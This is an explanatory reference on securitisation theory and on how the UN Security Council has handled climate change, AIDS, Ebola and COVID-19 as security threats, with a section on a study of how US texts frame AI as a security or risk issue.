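# How the United Nations and other intergovernmental bodies treat AI and new technologies as security threats

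## How an issue becomes a security matter at the United Nations

The United Nations (UN), which has 193 member states, was founded in 1945, at the end of the Second World War. Its Security Council has the main responsibility for international peace and security. For decades the Council dealt mostly with invasions, civil wars and ceasefires. Since the end of the Cold War, member states have also brought it issues that need not involve an army, including epidemics, climate change, cyber attacks and, since 2023, artificial intelligence (AI). Each time, some governments have welcomed the subject, and others have replied that it belonged elsewhere in the UN or with no international body.

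Scholars of international relations call the process that turns an issue into a security matter securitisation. Somebody presents the issue as a threat to survival, the people whose agreement is needed accept that claim, and unusual measures then seem justified. The term applies whether or not the danger is real. Even a grave danger may never become a security matter. President George W. Bush, however, made a security matter of a doubtful danger when he persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein held weapons of mass destruction ready for use.

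### Threats as speech acts

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language. A speech act is an utterance that performs an action, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". Wæver argued that "security" works the same way. A state's representative who calls a development a security matter claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. Wæver developed the idea from Cold War Europe, where the communist governments of the East regarded almost any contact between their societies and the West as a danger to the regime. Western politicians who wanted change tried to bring such contacts back into ordinary bargaining. Wæver summed up this movement as "less security, more politics" and coined the term desecuritisation for it.

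Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), turned this insight into a method for distinguishing securitisation from ordinary politicisation. Their terms have become standard. The securitising actor is the person, state or body that declares something a security threat. The referent object is whatever the actor claims is in danger, such as a state, a population or humanity. The audience is the group whose acceptance the actor needs. Extraordinary measures are steps outside normal politics, such as secrecy, emergency powers or force. A speech about a mortal danger is only a securitising move, and securitisation happens when the audience agrees. Buzan and Wæver's later definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), places that agreement "within a political community", which at the UN is mainly the member states.

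Critics have found two weaknesses in this account, the first of which is its reliance on words. The review article *'Securitization' revisited* gives Thierry Balzacq's definition of securitisation as an "assemblage of practices", which includes metaphors, images, emotions and policy tools. Whether these succeed depends on the context. An ambassador's warning about drones, for example, carries more weight in the week after a drone attack than in the month before it. Officials can also treat something as a threat without making a speech about it, by putting it on a sanctions list or handing it to an intelligence agency. Lene Hansen's work on honour killings raises a more serious problem. The people in most danger may be unable to speak at all, so an analyst who only collects speeches will miss them.

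The other weakness is that nobody has defined what counts as acceptance by the audience. *'Securitization' revisited* points out that without a criterion, researchers cannot easily show that one explanation is better than another. There may also be several audiences at once. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. Paul Roe separates moral support from formal support, using the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 as his example. Tony Blair did not win over the public, but he won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. The distinction applies well to the UN, where sympathetic speeches, however many, do not amount to a mandate.

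Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that much of what is called securitisation follows a different logic. He distinguished threats, which cause harm directly and are met with defence, from risks, which are conditions that make harm possible and are met with long-term precaution. A hostile state's missile is a threat in this sense, while lax safety standards in many laboratories are a risk. Corry called the politics of risk "riskification" and held that it has dangers of its own. A government that accepts talk of threat may use emergency powers, while one that accepts talk of risk is more likely to require inspections, reporting rules and safety margins.

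### Two predictions about the security label

Scholars disagree about whether anyone should want an issue securitised, and their disagreement yields two opposed predictions.

One prediction is that security framing brings attention, money and speed. Barry Buzan, quoted by Wæver, wrote that national security "has an enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization". Environmental campaigners used the label in the 1980s because it signals danger and sets a priority. *Infectious Diseases, Security and Ethics* similarly argues that calling HIV/AIDS a security threat in developing countries would probably mobilise resources, because governments that ignore an appeal to charity may respond to an appeal to self-interest.

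The opposite prediction is that security framing moves decisions to a few powerful states and crowds out development and rights. Wæver collected the reasons in his discussion of the environment. Security thinking assumes a contest of wills, but most pollution is unintentional. Security thinking also favours centralised responses from powerful state agencies, which Richard Moss considered the wrong tool for most environmental problems. And it encourages people to look for an enemy abroad, and so to overlook their own contribution to the problem. Wæver and Buzan both leaned towards treating the environment as an economic matter, where producers, consumers and tax officials would have to account for the cost of environmental damage.

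In *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, Elbe examined what could happen when a disease is treated as a security issue. He accepted that this could raise awareness and funds, but warned that it could also shift the response from civil society to military and intelligence organisations with the power to override patients' civil liberties. States might spend AIDS money first on their soldiers and elites, and describing the illness as an overwhelming threat would work against efforts to get people to see it as normal. Elbe concluded that securitisation theory could not resolve this dilemma.

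Elbe's dilemma implies that both predictions can come true in the same case, with the money arriving and the military deciding how to spend it. Both may also fail, because they depend on the audience accepting the claim. If it does not, the speeches may change very little. At the UN, acceptance depends on procedures that give some members of the audience far more say than others.

### Who decides at the UN

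The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, and on questions of substance any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to put an item on the agenda. A permanent member that fails to prevent a meeting on a subject can therefore still block any substantive decision there.

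The Council's powers come from the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. In Article 24, the member states give the Council primary responsibility for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Chapter VI covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. Under Article 34 of that chapter, the Council may investigate any dispute or situation that might cause international friction, to determine whether its continuation is likely to endanger peace. Its other powers under Chapter VI are mostly limited to making recommendations. Chapter VII gives it much stronger powers. To use them, the Council must first find under Article 39 that a situation threatens the peace, has already broken it or amounts to aggression by a state. It may then impose measures short of force, such as sanctions, under Article 41 or authorise armed force under Article 42, and its decisions bind every member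 state.

None of these articles depends on a particular technology. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the Charter as technology-neutral because its drafters wrote about effects and left the means open. In 1996 the International Court of Justice likewise held that the rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". How some articles apply to digital technology is less clear. Article 41 mentions the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which some lawyers read as covering digital networks. Article 42 mentions air, sea and land forces, so the Council would have to read it more broadly to authorise a cyber operation.

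The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Security Council Report calls findings under Articles 34 and 39 fundamentally political, and the Council's practice supports this view. In 2014, its members called an outbreak of Ebola a threat to the peace. The Charter's text would not stop them from saying the same of a computer program, but enough members would have to vote for it. Russia, for example, has argued that the main forum for cyber threats should be a process under the General Assembly, and has questioned how AI as a general theme relates to the Council's mandate. Such arguments about venue also concern which audience gets to accept or reject the claim that something is a security threat.

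States can raise a subject in the Council without a vote in several ways. The presidency rotates monthly, and the member that holds it often chooses a theme for a formal meeting, such as a briefing or an open debate, in which states outside the Council may also speak. One or more members can also call an Arria-formula meeting, which is informal and produces no official outcome. Security Council Report counted 23 Council meetings specifically on technology between late 2016 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of them Arria-formula meetings. This format lets members hear from engineers and company experts without a dispute over the agenda. But the Council has no permanent agenda item on technology and no regular cycle of reports, so its attention to the subject depends on the interests of whichever member holds the presidency. An informal expert group, which is voluntary, meets at working level and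 needs no Council decision to form, can provide some continuity, and Security Council Report recommends one for technology.

The outcome of a Security Council meeting matters more than the meeting itself, and many meetings end without a resolution or a presidential statement. A resolution is the Council's strongest outcome and normally the only one that imposes duties. A presidential statement is weaker but in one respect harder to obtain, because all fifteen members must agree to it.

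In the General Assembly, every member state has one vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions on security are only recommendations, but it can advance a new issue by commissioning reports, appointing groups of experts, opening negotiations and creating permanent bodies. It also approves the UN's budget, so attention from the Security Council does not by itself bring an issue UN money. The First Committee, one of the Assembly's six main committees, handles disarmament and international security. All member states sit on it, and each autumn it drafts resolutions that the full Assembly adopts or rejects.

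The UN conducts much of its business by consensus, which means that the chair puts forward a text and no state formally objects. If consensus fails in the General Assembly, a majority can call a vote. Several disarmament forums lack this option, so a single government can block a decision. A text adopted by consensus is evidence of wide acceptance, but the drafters may have achieved that acceptance by removing anything that would have committed anyone to act.

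### Five tests

With so many formats and products, almost any issue can look securitised to an observer who picks the right document. Rushton found little evidence that Security Council resolution 1308 had made HIV/AIDS a security issue, as many scholars believed, because UN bodies had not come to discuss the disease mainly in terms of security. The securitisation of climate change has failed by the strict standard of the Copenhagen School, the group around Buzan and Wæver, because Oels (2012) found no evidence of extraordinary measures. A looser standard that counted debates and speeches would give a different answer.

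The five tests below are this reference's own yardstick. No UN body uses them.

| Test | An issue passes when |
|---|---|
| Threat language in speeches | governments or senior UN officials describe it, in an intergovernmental body, as a danger to survival or to international peace |
| A formal meeting | the Council or a comparable body takes it up in an official meeting; an Arria-formula meeting is not enough |
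| An agreed text | member states adopt a resolution, presidential statement or consensus report that links it to security |
| A threat finding or binding duty | the Council finds a threat to the peace under Article 39, or states take on a legal obligation |
| A standing body | states create an institution for it that outlasts a single report or mandate |

The tests run roughly from least to most demanding, but an issue may pass a later one without passing an earlier one. For example, states have agreed through the General Assembly on a permanent UN forum for ICT security (the UN's term for the security of information and communications technologies, roughly cybersecurity between states), without a threat finding by the Security Council.

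Threat language shows only that someone has made a securitising move, while an agreed text or a binding duty shows that an audience has accepted at least part of it. A standing body may show that states take the danger seriously enough to pay for an office, or that they have turned an emergency into routine administration. The latter is closer to Corry's politics of risk and sometimes amounts to desecuritisation. Funding should be assessed separately, since an issue could pass all five tests and still receive little money.

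### Finding securitisation in texts: a study of the United States

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) shows how researchers can detect securitisation. It examines 25 speech acts about AI from the United States, drawn from government documents, statements by technical and scientific organisations and individual experts, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. Each text had to come through an established channel, and its author had to have the authority or expertise to influence public debate.

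The two researchers marked passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the initial codes from securitisation theory and added others after a first reading. They counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together. To interpret the counts, they used a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues that builds on the distinction between threat and risk. In this scheme, threat language justifies exceptional measures for the sake of survival, risk language justifies precaution, and the language of normal politics justifies trade-offs with other goods.

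"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 occurrences, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had only 383. "Regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" seven times. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. American writers on AI thus tended to write about rules when they discussed risk, and about armed forces when they discussed an adversary.

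The sharpest contrast is between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the President and Congress.

| Share of all coded passages in the document | Executive order (2023) | Commission report (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report. Two of the 25 texts contained no security framing, including a 2024 speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken on AI and sustainable development.

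Outside government, the referent object, or the thing presented as in danger, was different. In most of the scientific and technical texts it was humanity. Buzan and Wæver call this pattern macrosecuritisation, in which many national threats can be grouped under a global one. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, described the same danger in their statements but called for governance and research instead of emergency measures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, instead presented the United States and the "free world" as under threat from rivals such as China in a 2024 essay.

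Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells inferred from these patterns that rivalry between states and the habits of defence institutions encourage talk of threats. They inferred that administrative agencies with existing regulatory tools favour talk of risk, because they can fit a new problem into existing rules, and that scientists who see dangers crossing borders favour talk of humanity. They also considered whether party politics explained the differences, since the threat-based documents came mostly from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they had too few texts to tell.

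They argue that a government that sees AI mainly as a contest with a rival is likely to militarise it, race ahead with less caution and find agreements harder to reach. In the extreme case, they suggest, a state might attack another's data centres to stop it from gaining an unbeatable lead. But measures that a state takes for its own security can also make other states safer, such as requiring AI developers to block help with biological weapons. They draw a parallel with biological weapons programmes, which states gave up on national security grounds before negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention. On balance, they prefer to manage risks within ordinary politics, and they note that many proposals, such as a duty to report the training of large models, do not require securitisation.

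The evidence for the use of security language is stronger than the evidence for its drivers and consequences. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells selected government documents that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so their counts cannot show how common such language is in American policy as a whole. For example, a report by a commission with "national security" in its name was almost certain to use the vocabulary they counted. They also did not measure outcomes, so the claims about racing, lost agreements and shared benefits rest on theory and analogy.

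A study of one country's texts can suggest what language one permanent member might bring to the UN, but not whether China, Russia or the African and Latin American states would accept it. UN texts also differ from a White House order because dozens of governments bargain over each phrase, so a count of the word "threat" may measure which governments gave way in the last week of talks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Nathan Sears, who blames rivalry between great powers for most past failures to securitise dangers to humanity as a whole. Testing that explanation requires cases in which several powers had to respond to the same claim, and the Security Council's debates on climate change and epidemic disease are the longest-running ones available.

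## Climate change and epidemic disease in the Security Council

The United Kingdom, which held the Security Council presidency, brought climate change to the Council on 17 April 2007 through an open debate on energy, security and climate. Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, warned of migration on an unprecedented scale and sharper competition for food, water and energy. She argued that a Council charged with preventing conflict had to consider what makes conflict more likely. A group of retired American generals and admirals had just lent support to this argument by calling climate change "a threat multiplier", a danger that makes other dangers worse. According to the United Nations (2007), 55 countries signed up to speak, a record for a thematic debate.

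The speakers disagreed less about the danger of climate change than about whether the Council should handle it. China's representative said the Council had "neither the professional competence in handling climate change" nor wide enough participation to produce proposals that others would accept. Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, accused the Council of encroaching on the General Assembly and on the Economic and Social Council, the UN organ for development questions. Papua New Guinea, on behalf of the Pacific islands, said that climate change threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations, and asked the Council to keep the matter under continuous review. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007), Congo's representative said the Council should sound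 the alarm and let other bodies work out the strategy.

The Pacific states then turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In June 2009 the Assembly adopted their resolution inviting UN organs, within their mandates, to intensify their work on climate change, "including its possible security implications". The resolution did not define how far the Security Council's mandate covered climate change.

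Germany held a second open debate on climate change in July 2011. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the Council that climate change worsened threats to peace and was itself "a threat to international peace and security". Marcus Stephen, the president of Nauru, asked members to recognise this formally, appoint a special representative and assess whether the UN could cope with the consequences. Members agreed to none of these requests, but issued a presidential statement expressing concern that possible effects of climate change "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats". They also asked the Secretary-General to include "contextual information" on the issue in his reports (United Nations, *Security Council, in Statement, Says 'Contextual Information' on Possible Security Implications*, 2011). Weinlich (2011), in *Climate change before the UN Security Council*, noted that the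 65 or so speakers seemed almost more interested in whether the Council was the right place for the debate than in food supplies or rising seas.

The statement is still the Council's only thematic text on climate change. Members made more progress with texts on particular places. In March 2017, after visiting the Lake Chad region, where the armed group Boko Haram was active, they unanimously adopted resolution 2349. In one paragraph, they recognised that climate change, "among other factors", affected the region's stability, and called for governments and the UN to assess and manage the risks. Similar paragraphs soon appeared in texts on Somalia, Mali and Darfur.

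In 2020 Germany and like-minded members created an informal expert group on climate and security, which no permanent member could veto. By 2025 Guyana, Panama, South Korea and Slovenia co-chaired it. Security Council Report's *Climate, Peace and Security* (2025) lists the group's meetings that year on Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan, Haiti, Libya and other cases, often held shortly before the Council discussed the country or renewed a mission's mandate.

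### The veto of December 2021

Supporters still wanted a resolution on climate change as a subject in its own right. Germany circulated a draft in 2020 but never tabled it, because China, Russia and the United States objected. The United States was the strongest opponent, according to The Wire, an Indian news site. US opposition ended after Joe Biden became president, and on 13 December 2021 Ireland and Niger put a narrower text to the vote. It had 113 co-sponsors. Twelve Council members voted in favour, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained. The draft failed because Russia's vote counted as a veto.

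Ireland and Niger had asked for little. Third World Network, a non-governmental organisation that follows such negotiations for developing countries, quotes their three requests to the Secretary-General:

- to report within two years on the security effects of climate change in places already on the Council's agenda, with recommendations;
- to cover the subject in his regular reports on missions and themes;
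- to make climate risk "a central component" of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict.

Crisis Group, which researches armed conflicts, called the text relatively modest. In a joint commentary, the research institutes SIPRI and NUPI judged its main purpose to be symbolic. They compared it with resolution 1325 of 2000, which had put women, peace and security permanently on the Council's agenda. The strongest wording that PBS quoted from the draft referred to effects potentially "posing a key risk to global peace, security and stability". In Corry's terms, this is the language of risk, and it falls short of the finding that would allow the Council to impose binding measures.

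The three states that withheld their support gave different reasons. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that directly linking climate and security would divert attention from the real causes of conflict in particular countries. He also complained that the sponsors had ignored objections, and offered an alternative text confined to the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. India's ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, thought the sponsors wanted to evade their responsibilities under the UN climate convention, the treaty under which states negotiate emission cuts and finance. He said that developed countries owed $1 trillion in climate finance, and that the draft would hand the subject to the Council, which did not work by consensus or reflect developing countries' interests. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, used the scholars' term in calling on states to avoid the "securitization" of climate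 issues. He feared it would give rich countries new excuses, and suggested that the Council continue to work case by case.

Kenya voted for the draft but had declined to co-sponsor it without broader agreement. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* records that Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, said some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed a retreat from developed countries' commitments at the climate conference in Glasgow a month earlier, and asked what had changed. His question shows that suspicion of the sponsors' motives extended to states that voted with them.

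### Mandate, expertise and representation

Opponents argue, much as they did in 2007, that the Council lacks the mandate, expertise and representativeness to handle climate change. Supporters reply that they only want it to consider how droughts, floods and rising seas affect the conflicts it already deals with and the peacekeepers it has already sent, and that nobody wants it to run climate policy.

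The missions' mandates support the supporters' view on the first point. The Danish Institute for International Studies' *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (2026) counts 11 missions whose work now reflects climate risks. The Council has used climate language in mandates to ask for analysis, reports and risk management, and has not tried to set emission targets or tell a government how to produce its energy. In 2007 Ghana's representative told the Council that nomadic herders were arming themselves with assault rifles against farmers impatient with their cattle. In early 2025 the UN's offices for West and Central Africa held a workshop in Dakar on how herders and farmers could live together. This is ordinary conflict prevention, and the General Assembly does not seem to have lost anything by it. Russia's worry about precedent is harder to test, because a general resolution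 might have led to more than the paragraphs on single countries did.

The Council has relied on other bodies for expertise it lacked. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already covered climate science, and it later became a model for the UN's scientific panel on AI. The UN's political, peacekeeping, development and environment arms set up the Climate Security Mechanism in 2018 to advise on conflicts. According to its *CSM Annual Progress Report* (2026), the Mechanism has ten advisers in the field, who contributed to 40 risk assessments and political analyses in 2025. Their work included an alert for the 2025 flood season in South Sudan.

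The evidence these advisers work with supports a cautious claim that climate change can contribute to conflict. Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme, told the Council in November 2025 that the routes from climate to conflict are complex, and that climate change is often one of several factors. Greece's delegate said that the drought of 2006 to 2010 may have added to the tensions behind Syria's civil war. Russia replied that science did not support the link, which goes too far. But a link that varies from place to place favours China's case-by-case approach over a general rule.

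The supporters' reply does not address the objection about representation. The five permanent members include some of the largest emitters but no Pacific island state. Yet this imbalance benefited the opponents in 2021, when one permanent member blocked the draft that a majority of the UN's members had co-sponsored. Nebenzia called the veto "a key piece of insurance", and in the same speech called Western domination of the Council an anachronism.

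### The United States changes the wording

After the veto, supporters stopped seeking a thematic resolution and focused on keeping climate change in the Council's regular discussions. They held another open debate in June 2023. Several members signed joint pledges to raise the subject systematically, and by 2025 nine of the Council's fifteen members had joined. These members read statements to the press before meetings on Yemen, Libya, South Sudan and other topics.

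Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 turned the United States from a supporter into an opponent. In September he told the General Assembly that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". At the Council's only formal climate meeting that year, on 6 November, the American representative said his government wanted to bring the UN "back to basics", which for the Council meant work directly related to peace and security. He also criticised an unnamed permanent member that produced more than 26 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. Russia repeated its objection, according to the United Nations' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict*. China said climate disasters had worsened instability in the Sahel and Central Africa, and accepted that the Council could examine the link in conflicts already on its agenda.

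The American position had practical effects because the United States is the penholder on South Sudan, the member that drafts the Council's texts on that country. When the UN mission there came up for renewal in spring 2025, the American draft replaced "climate change" with "environmental change" or "natural disasters". The European and African members objected, as did Panama, South Korea and Guyana. The United States put the old words back, as Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2025) describes. ISS Today, published by an African security institute, traced the changes to Trump's domestic policy on climate and gender.

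A year later the United States tried again and succeeded. Its draft referred to "environmental change, flooding and drought", and this time the United States refused European requests to restore the earlier term. The Council adopted resolution 2820 on 30 April 2026 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining mainly because they thought the text put undue pressure on South Sudan's government. Colombia's delegate regretted the lack of climate references and warned that it would weaken the mission's ability to anticipate trouble, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2820 (2026)* (2026).

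The Council's changing membership may explain part of the difference. Four of the nine pledging members left at the end of 2025, including three of the expert group's four co-chairs. The remaining supporters also had more urgent things to defend. Security Council Report's *UN Mission in South Sudan (UNMISS)* (2026) reports that the United States wanted to cut the troop ceiling from 17,000 to 7,000, and that members negotiated a ceiling of 12,500. The African members concentrated on the mission's role in elections.

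It is less clear how much losing the term matters. In January 2026 the Danish institute had advised supporters that naming floods, droughts or food shortages instead of "climate change" might sometimes let missions address the risks with less opposition. The wording that Colombia regretted is close to what the institute suggested, and missions can still watch for floods under it. But supporters lost a term they had spent years getting members to accept, which had let them connect floods in one mission's area to drought in another's.

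On 29 April 2026, the day before that vote, diplomats met at Germany's mission to the UN for the Berlin Climate and Security Conference (2026). Nauru's ambassador, Lara Daniel, said the subject was still contested in New York, but "on the ground, the work is moving ahead". The organisers' summary called the Security Council the agenda's "most contested frontier".

The states most at risk have turned to other UN bodies. Vanuatu led a campaign in the General Assembly for an opinion from the International Court of Justice, which advised in July 2025 that states must exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. In September 2026 the Assembly pledged to help countries threatened by rising seas (Gearino, 2026, *Climate Crisis Is No Longer a ‘Distant Warning,’ UN Leader Says*). That same week, Trump argued at the Assembly against cutting emissions (Azhar, 2026, *Competing Climate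 Visions Clash at UN General Assembly*). Britain, which had started the Security Council debate in 2007, appointed a special envoy for climate security in November 2026.

### AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19

After the 2021 veto, Niger's ambassador, Abdou Abarry, asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not one on climate change. Ban had already raised the two subjects together in November 2011, when he told the Council that pandemics and the effects of climate change were both "daunting challenges" to peace, according to IISD (2011), a sustainable development institute. But the Council has treated diseases differently from climate change, and some diseases differently from others.

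The Security Council held its first meeting on a health issue in January 2000, when US Vice-President Al Gore chaired a session on AIDS in Africa. In July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1308, stressing that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The measures were much narrower than this warning. They concerned peacekeepers, who might catch HIV on a mission or carry it to one, and consisted mainly of training, counselling and voluntary, confidential testing. In a 2006 article in *African Affairs*, Alan Whiteside, Alex de Waal and Tsadkan Gebre-Tensae found little support for two common premises of the security argument, that African armies always had higher infection rates than civilians and that AIDS was about to break them.

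The Council adopted its strongest text in response to Ebola. By September 2014 the virus was spreading out of control in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and airlines and neighbouring states were cutting the three countries off. Their presidents had written to the Secretary-General to ask for a coordinated international response. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that normally avoids working with armies, had called for military as well as civilian teams trained for biological disasters. On 18 September the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which the United States had drafted and more than 130 states co-sponsored. In it, the Council determined that the outbreak's unprecedented extent "constitutes a threat to international peace and security".

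This wording comes from Article 39 of the UN Charter, and the Council had never before applied it to a disease. But the Council did not cite Chapter VII or order anyone to act. It called on states to lift travel and border restrictions and urged them to send medical staff, supplies and field hospitals. It also argued, much as advocates of climate resolutions do, that the outbreak could undo peacebuilding gains in countries that had recently emerged from civil war, including Liberia, where UN peacekeepers were still deployed.

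Ban announced a UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, the first UN mission created for a health emergency, and the General Assembly endorsed it the next day. The Council's finding added urgency, but the Council did not provide the mission's mandate or money. The mission, based in Ghana, aimed to have 70 per cent of patients isolated and 70 per cent of burials made safe within 60 days. Parts of Sierra Leone missed these targets. The mission closed in July 2015.

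An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, reviewed the response in 2015 for the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. It credited the mission with mobilising political support and resources but found its coordination weaker, partly because it bypassed aid agencies' existing arrangements. The panel advised against a full UN mission in future health emergencies. Another panel, appointed by Ban, reported in 2016 and preferred a clear line of command from WHO to the Secretary-General. Neither panel could say exactly how much the mission had helped to end the epidemic, because new cases in Liberia were already falling while the mission was still deploying.

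The military part of the response had similar problems. The United States sent nearly 3,000 troops to Liberia, where they built 11 treatment units. *The New York Times* reported in April 2015 that these units had treated 28 Ebola patients. The soldiers came at the request of Liberia's government and did not take over from civilian doctors, so this was not quite what Elbe had feared for AIDS. But they were slow, and they built the units for an epidemic that had already begun to shrink.

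COVID-19 killed far more people but drew a weaker and later response from the Council. On 23 March 2020 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a worldwide ceasefire so that health workers could fight the virus. The Council did not support his call until 1 July, 100 days later. France and Tunisia had a draft, and no member openly opposed a ceasefire, but the United States and China disagreed over the wording. The United States first wanted the text to mention the virus's Chinese origin. It then refused any mention of WHO, which Trump accused of favouring China, while China insisted on one. In May the United States also rejected a compromise that referred only to specialised health agencies. The drafters finally cited a General Assembly resolution that mentioned WHO, without naming WHO in their own text.

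In resolution 2532 the Council demanded an end to hostilities in all the conflicts on its agenda, except for operations against certain terrorist groups, and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. Few warring parties stopped fighting because of it. Members described the pandemic as "likely to endanger" peace and security, a phrase from Chapter VI of the Charter, which gives the Council weaker powers.

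| Council text | How it links the subject to security | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1308 on HIV/AIDS (2000) | "may pose a risk to stability and security" | Training and voluntary testing for peacekeepers |
| Presidential statement on climate change (2011) | "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats" | Contextual information in UN reports |
| Resolution 2177 on Ebola (2014) | "constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Medical aid and an end to travel restrictions |
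| Resolution 2349 on Lake Chad (2017) | effects of climate change "on the stability of the Region" | Risk assessment and management |
| Resolution 2532 on COVID-19 (2020) | "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | A ceasefire and a 90-day humanitarian pause |

### Why Ebola became a threat to the peace and climate change did not

The scale of the danger does not explain the pattern. Ebola killed about 11,300 people in West Africa, a small fraction of the deaths from AIDS or COVID-19, and unlike climate change, it did not threaten to submerge any country.

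The Ebola outbreak, however, was limited in place and time, so the Council could call it a threat in September 2014 and expect to stop doing so within a year or two. AIDS had no such limits, which may be why members called it only a risk even though no great power objected to the resolution. Climate change has no foreseeable end, so a finding that it threatens the peace would be close to permanent and could apply to almost any country.

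The governments concerned had also asked for help, which removed the usual worry about interference in a state's internal affairs. Their requests do not fully explain the difference, because the Pacific islands asked too, in 2007 and 2011. But the three West African governments wanted the same thing and no other vulnerable country spoke against them, while developing countries were divided on climate change. The Group of 77 opposed the first debate on behalf of many states that stood to suffer from warming, and India voted against the 2021 draft while demanding more money for climate action.

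The Ebola resolution blamed nobody and threatened no great power's interests, so China and Russia had no reason to keep the virus off the agenda. Climate change, however, affects the interests of every large emitter. The 2021 draft resolution would have placed little burden on them, but they had already heard proposals for stronger measures. In the 2011 debate, Bolivia proposed an international tribunal to punish states that broke their commitments to cut emissions, and a 20 per cent cut in military spending to pay for climate measures. India and China feared the opposite, that rich countries would use the Council to avoid their obligations.

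States could also help at once against Ebola by sending doctors and laboratories and reopening their borders. Advocates of the climate draft could offer only reports and better analysis, because the measures that would slow warming are the responsibility of energy and finance ministries and fall under another treaty. A finding that climate change was a threat would have pointed towards powers, such as sanctions, that none of the sponsors proposed to use.

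COVID-19 helps to distinguish between these explanations. It was an acute emergency that struck every member of the Council, and the Council could respond by calling for a ceasefire. But two permanent members risked embarrassment, which was enough to delay the text for 100 days. Sears's explanation, rivalry between great powers, fits this case well but fits climate change less well. The United States opposed a resolution in 2020, voted for one in 2021 and was removing references to climate change from mandates by 2025, while its rivalry with China continued. Its position changed after its elections. With so few cases, and with Ebola having every advantage, nobody can say which advantage mattered most, but the evidence better supports an explanation based on the permanent members' interests than one based on the size of the danger.

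### Whether the security label changed policy

Researchers have found it easier to trace the use of the security label than to measure its effects. For AIDS, there is some evidence that attention brought money and crowded out other needs, as predicted. In a 2008 article in *Health Policy and Planning*, Jeremy Shiffman used donors' spending data from 1992 to 2005 to compare aid for HIV/AIDS with aid for population programmes, health systems and other infectious diseases. The share for HIV/AIDS grew rapidly while population aid stagnated, and in several African countries AIDS money matched or exceeded the entire national health budget. Shiffman concluded that displacement had probably occurred, though it was softened by a quadrupling of total health and population aid. However, he was measuring the priority that donors gave to AIDS, which owed much to patients' campaigns and cheaper drugs as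 well as to talk of security.

Ebola allows a more direct test, because the Council had asked states to lift their travel restrictions, in line with WHO's advice. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare, writing in WHO's *Bulletin* in 2017, compared countries' travel rules during the epidemic with that advice and found that more than fifty countries had exceeded or disregarded it. The comparison cannot rule out that some would have gone further without the resolution. But these governments did not keep their borders open, despite the Council's unanimous finding of a threat to the peace. The more lasting changes belong to the politics of risk and came through WHO, whose members created a permanent emergencies programme in 2016 and adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025.

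In a 2012 experiment, Teresa Myers and colleagues gave each of about 1,100 Americans one of three newspaper-style articles, which presented climate change as an environmental, public health or national security issue, and asked which emotions each passage aroused. The health article aroused the most hope. The security article seemed to anger some of the readers who already doubted or dismissed climate change, the group a security argument would most need to persuade. The experiment measured emotional reactions to a text rather than support for a policy over time, and its findings may not apply to ambassadors, who act on instructions.

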